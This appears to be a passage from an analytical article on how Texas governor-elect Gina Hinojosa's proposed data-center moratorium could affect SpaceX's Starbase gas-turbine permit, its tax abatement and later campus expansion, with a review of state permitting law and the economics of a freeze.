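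Abbott, a Republican, lost the election to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa on 3 November. Ten days later his office told the agency that ERCOT had finished gathering information on community impacts, and the agency resumed issuing permits.

That decision was early by the wording of Abbott's letter. ERCOT will not deliver its full findings until 10 December, the day after the Starbase vote, and the Public Utility Commission plans to discuss them on 17 December. The best defense of the decision is that ERCOT already had answers from 93 percent of 465 projects, so the last few weeks may add little that would change an air permit. But the agency did not explain how it would use the findings, as Public Citizen complained.

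SpaceX was among the first to benefit. *SpaceX (NASDAQ: SPCE) Wins Texas Air Permit 24 Days Early* (Scott, 2026) reports that the agency issued eight permits for electric generating facilities on 16 November, three of them to SpaceX. Kathryn Guerra, a Public Citizen campaigner who used to work at the agency, accused it of moving the permits forward "quickly and quietly". If this was a favor, SpaceX was not the only company to receive it. Thomas counted 2.9 GW of on-site gas plants for data centers approved in those few days, about a quarter of it from SpaceX's turbines.

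### What Hinojosa has promised

According to *Texas hits brakes on data centers* (Bickerton, 2026), Hinojosa pledged an "immediate moratorium on data centers" until the legislature puts "real protections" in place. In July she had called more specifically for a ban on new approvals. She wants a law that would make data center companies hire "skilled, licensed, union labor" and stop them from using non-disclosure agreements. Banning those agreements could have helped Brownsville's commissioners.

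The governor-elect has said she would work with Musk "on our terms" (Landymore, 2026, *Governor-Elect of Texas Announces Plans to Control Elon Musk*). TechRadar's *It is not that I hate data centers* quotes her as objecting to how the companies "are taking advantage of Texas", not to the buildings themselves. If she keeps the ban's July wording, it would not cover a plant that already has its permit.

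*Elon Musk wants to build a $24 billion gas-powered AI supercomputer*, published by the technology site Tom's Hardware on 11 November, cites Bloomberg in reporting that the campus could face "headwinds" from her. It adds that building in a company town could mean less local opposition. The headline describes a 10 GW site that "goes up for approval in December", which is misleading because the vote is only on taxes and 10 GW is Musk's 2027 target for all of SpaceX's sites together.

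The article also appeared five days before SpaceX received its air permit, which was the easiest thing for a new governor to delay. In *The Blue Wave May Not Stop Musk's Texas Data Center Ambitions*, Vaughan was more skeptical of her influence, and that view now looks right for the first turbines at Starbase.

### What a new governor can do

A Texas governor has limited control over the environmental commission. Its three full-time commissioners serve six-year terms, with one term ending every two years. The governor appoints them with the consent of the state senate, and Abbott appointed or reappointed all three. The Texas constitution lets a governor remove his or her own appointees, with the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, but not a predecessor's. Hinojosa can make one of the other commissioners chair as soon as she takes office. The next term ends on 31 August 2027, and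 unless someone leaves early, she will not have appointed a majority until the end of August 2029.

She can send the agency a letter like Abbott's. His worked because the commissioners went along with it; state law gives the commission, not the governor, the power to issue permits. They may be less willing to do the same for her. A company whose application met every published requirement could also sue if the agency refused to decide it. Still, her request would be harder to dismiss as partisan because Abbott made the same one.

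Texas governors can issue orders with the force of law during a declared disaster. Hinojosa could try to argue that data centers are causing a disaster by endangering the grid or the water supply, but that would stretch the definition of a disaster and almost certainly lead to a lawsuit.

A law would be much stronger than the governor's letter but would take longer. The legislature meets from 12 January to 31 May 2027. It normally cannot pass bills in the first 60 days, but the governor can lift that restriction for a subject by declaring it an emergency. Data center opposition in Texas comes from both parties, so a bill could win Republican votes. A new law normally takes effect about 90 days after the session ends, at the end of August, unless two-thirds of each house vote to start it at once. If a moratorium passed without that majority, only the governor's letter would hold back new permits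 for more than seven months after the inauguration.

Her veto is useful mainly for bargaining. She could reject a bill that sped up permits or stopped cities from imposing their own moratoria, and the legislature would need a two-thirds vote in both houses to override her. She could also strike individual items from the state budget. Neither power lets her stop a data center, but lawmakers who want her signature on other bills might agree to the protections she is seeking.

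### Permits and tax deals already signed

SpaceX's turbine permit is fairly secure. The governor cannot cancel it, and the commission generally needs a reason to suspend or revoke a permit, such as a violation or a false statement in the application. The company would also be entitled to notice and a hearing. The Texas constitution prohibits retroactive laws, which makes it easier for lawmakers to restrict future permits than to take away existing ones. The state can still enforce pollution limits and tighten its rules for operating plants.

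SpaceX may have given the commission a reason to act. On 13 November, environmental groups filed a complaint alleging that the company had started construction at the site without authorization. According to Scott, SpaceX answered that federal law allows such turbines to run for up to a year before they need a permit. If the commission sided with the groups, it would be more likely to fine SpaceX than to revoke a permit it had just granted.

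The governor has no say in a city's tax abatement, and the constitution would protect an agreement signed on 9 December as a contract. Starbase and SpaceX could agree to cancel it, but that is unlikely while SpaceX employees run the city.

A mistake in the vote itself is the more realistic threat to the tax abatement. Under Texas conflict-of-interest law, a court can undo a decision that would not have passed without the votes of officials who broke the rules. If either Mayor Bobby Peden or Commissioner Jordan Buss failed to file the required affidavit about working for SpaceX, neither could properly vote. The abatement could not pass without them, so SpaceX could lose all of it.

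Hinojosa would have a direct say if SpaceX sought relief from school taxes. That relief could be worth more to the company than anything Starbase can offer.

### This campus and its expansion

Most of what Hinojosa could do would affect later phases of the campus and leave the first turbines running.

| Action | Effect on the turbines already approved | Effect on expansion |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze on new air permits | Little or none | Could block the fuel cells if SpaceX has no permit for them by then |
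| Pause on grid connections | None while the campus stays off the grid | Could deny SpaceX a backup supply |
| State law against new data center approvals | Little, unless lawmakers also restricted operating plants | Could stop later phases |
| State ban on tax abatements | None on the permit, and probably none on a signed tax deal | Could prevent a new tax deal for later phases |
| Enforcement over early construction | Possible fine, or suspension in a serious case | Could make regulators more cautious |

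Because the existing permit also covers the permanent turbines, SpaceX can count on roughly 700 MW. It applied for the fuel cell permit 67 days before Hinojosa takes office, and its turbine permit took 69 days. At the same pace, the agency would issue the fuel cell permit on 21 January, two days after the inauguration, but Abbott's pause slowed the turbine permit and the agency can now move faster. Thomas found 38 pending permits for on-site gas plants and expected the state to approve 6 to 10 GW before the inauguration.

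The turbines' 700 MW may not be enough even for the first $24 billion of construction. The Arizona campus would cost about $50 billion for 6 GW, or a little over $8 billion per gigawatt. At that ratio, $24 billion would build nearly 3 GW, about four times what the turbines can supply. The two budgets may not be comparable, since only one may include computers, which can cost far more than the buildings that house them. But if they are, a freeze that applied to the fuel cells would limit the campus SpaceX has announced, not just a distant extension.

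### The November votes and the cost of a halt

Data centers also did badly outside Texas in November. Voters sided against them in 37 of 38 local ballot contests, according to a Fortune count that Occhino cites. The count excludes candidate races such as Hinojosa's and local contests with incomplete results. It also combines every kind of question, so it doesn't show whether voters wanted a ban, tighter zoning or just no tax break. These questions tend to reach the ballot where opposition is already organized, so the result is strong evidence that data centers lose when opponents force a vote, but weaker evidence of what people think in towns that never held one.

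One economic argument against a moratorium is that Texas has a lot to lose. Bickerton cites a CNN figure that about a quarter of the AI construction planned in the United States is due to take place there. A halt delays wages for builders and tax revenue for counties and schools, and if a company moves to another state, the area loses both permanently. At the illustrative rate of 40 cents, a one-year delay to the Starbase campus would postpone about $55 million in county tax. A city that had waived its own tax would lose little from a delay.

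A freeze would do the most harm to half-built projects. Thomas describes a campus south of Dallas, intended for Anthropic, whose developer has a $15 billion loan and a permit for about 490 MW of the planned 1.6 GW, and needs a second permit for the rest. A freeze could leave the developer with finished buildings and no power for them, and put construction crews out of work. Lawmakers could reduce that harm by exempting projects already under construction, but that would reward companies that started building before they had all their permits.

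Texas as a whole would lose fewer jobs in the short run from a freeze on new permits than one might expect from the size of the industry. Developers have not yet started building about 21 GW of the on-site gas plants that the state has approved for data centers, and they could build those during a freeze if they had customers for the power. Hinojosa's pledge may have sped up some projects, since companies that expect a halt in January have reason to get their permits in December.
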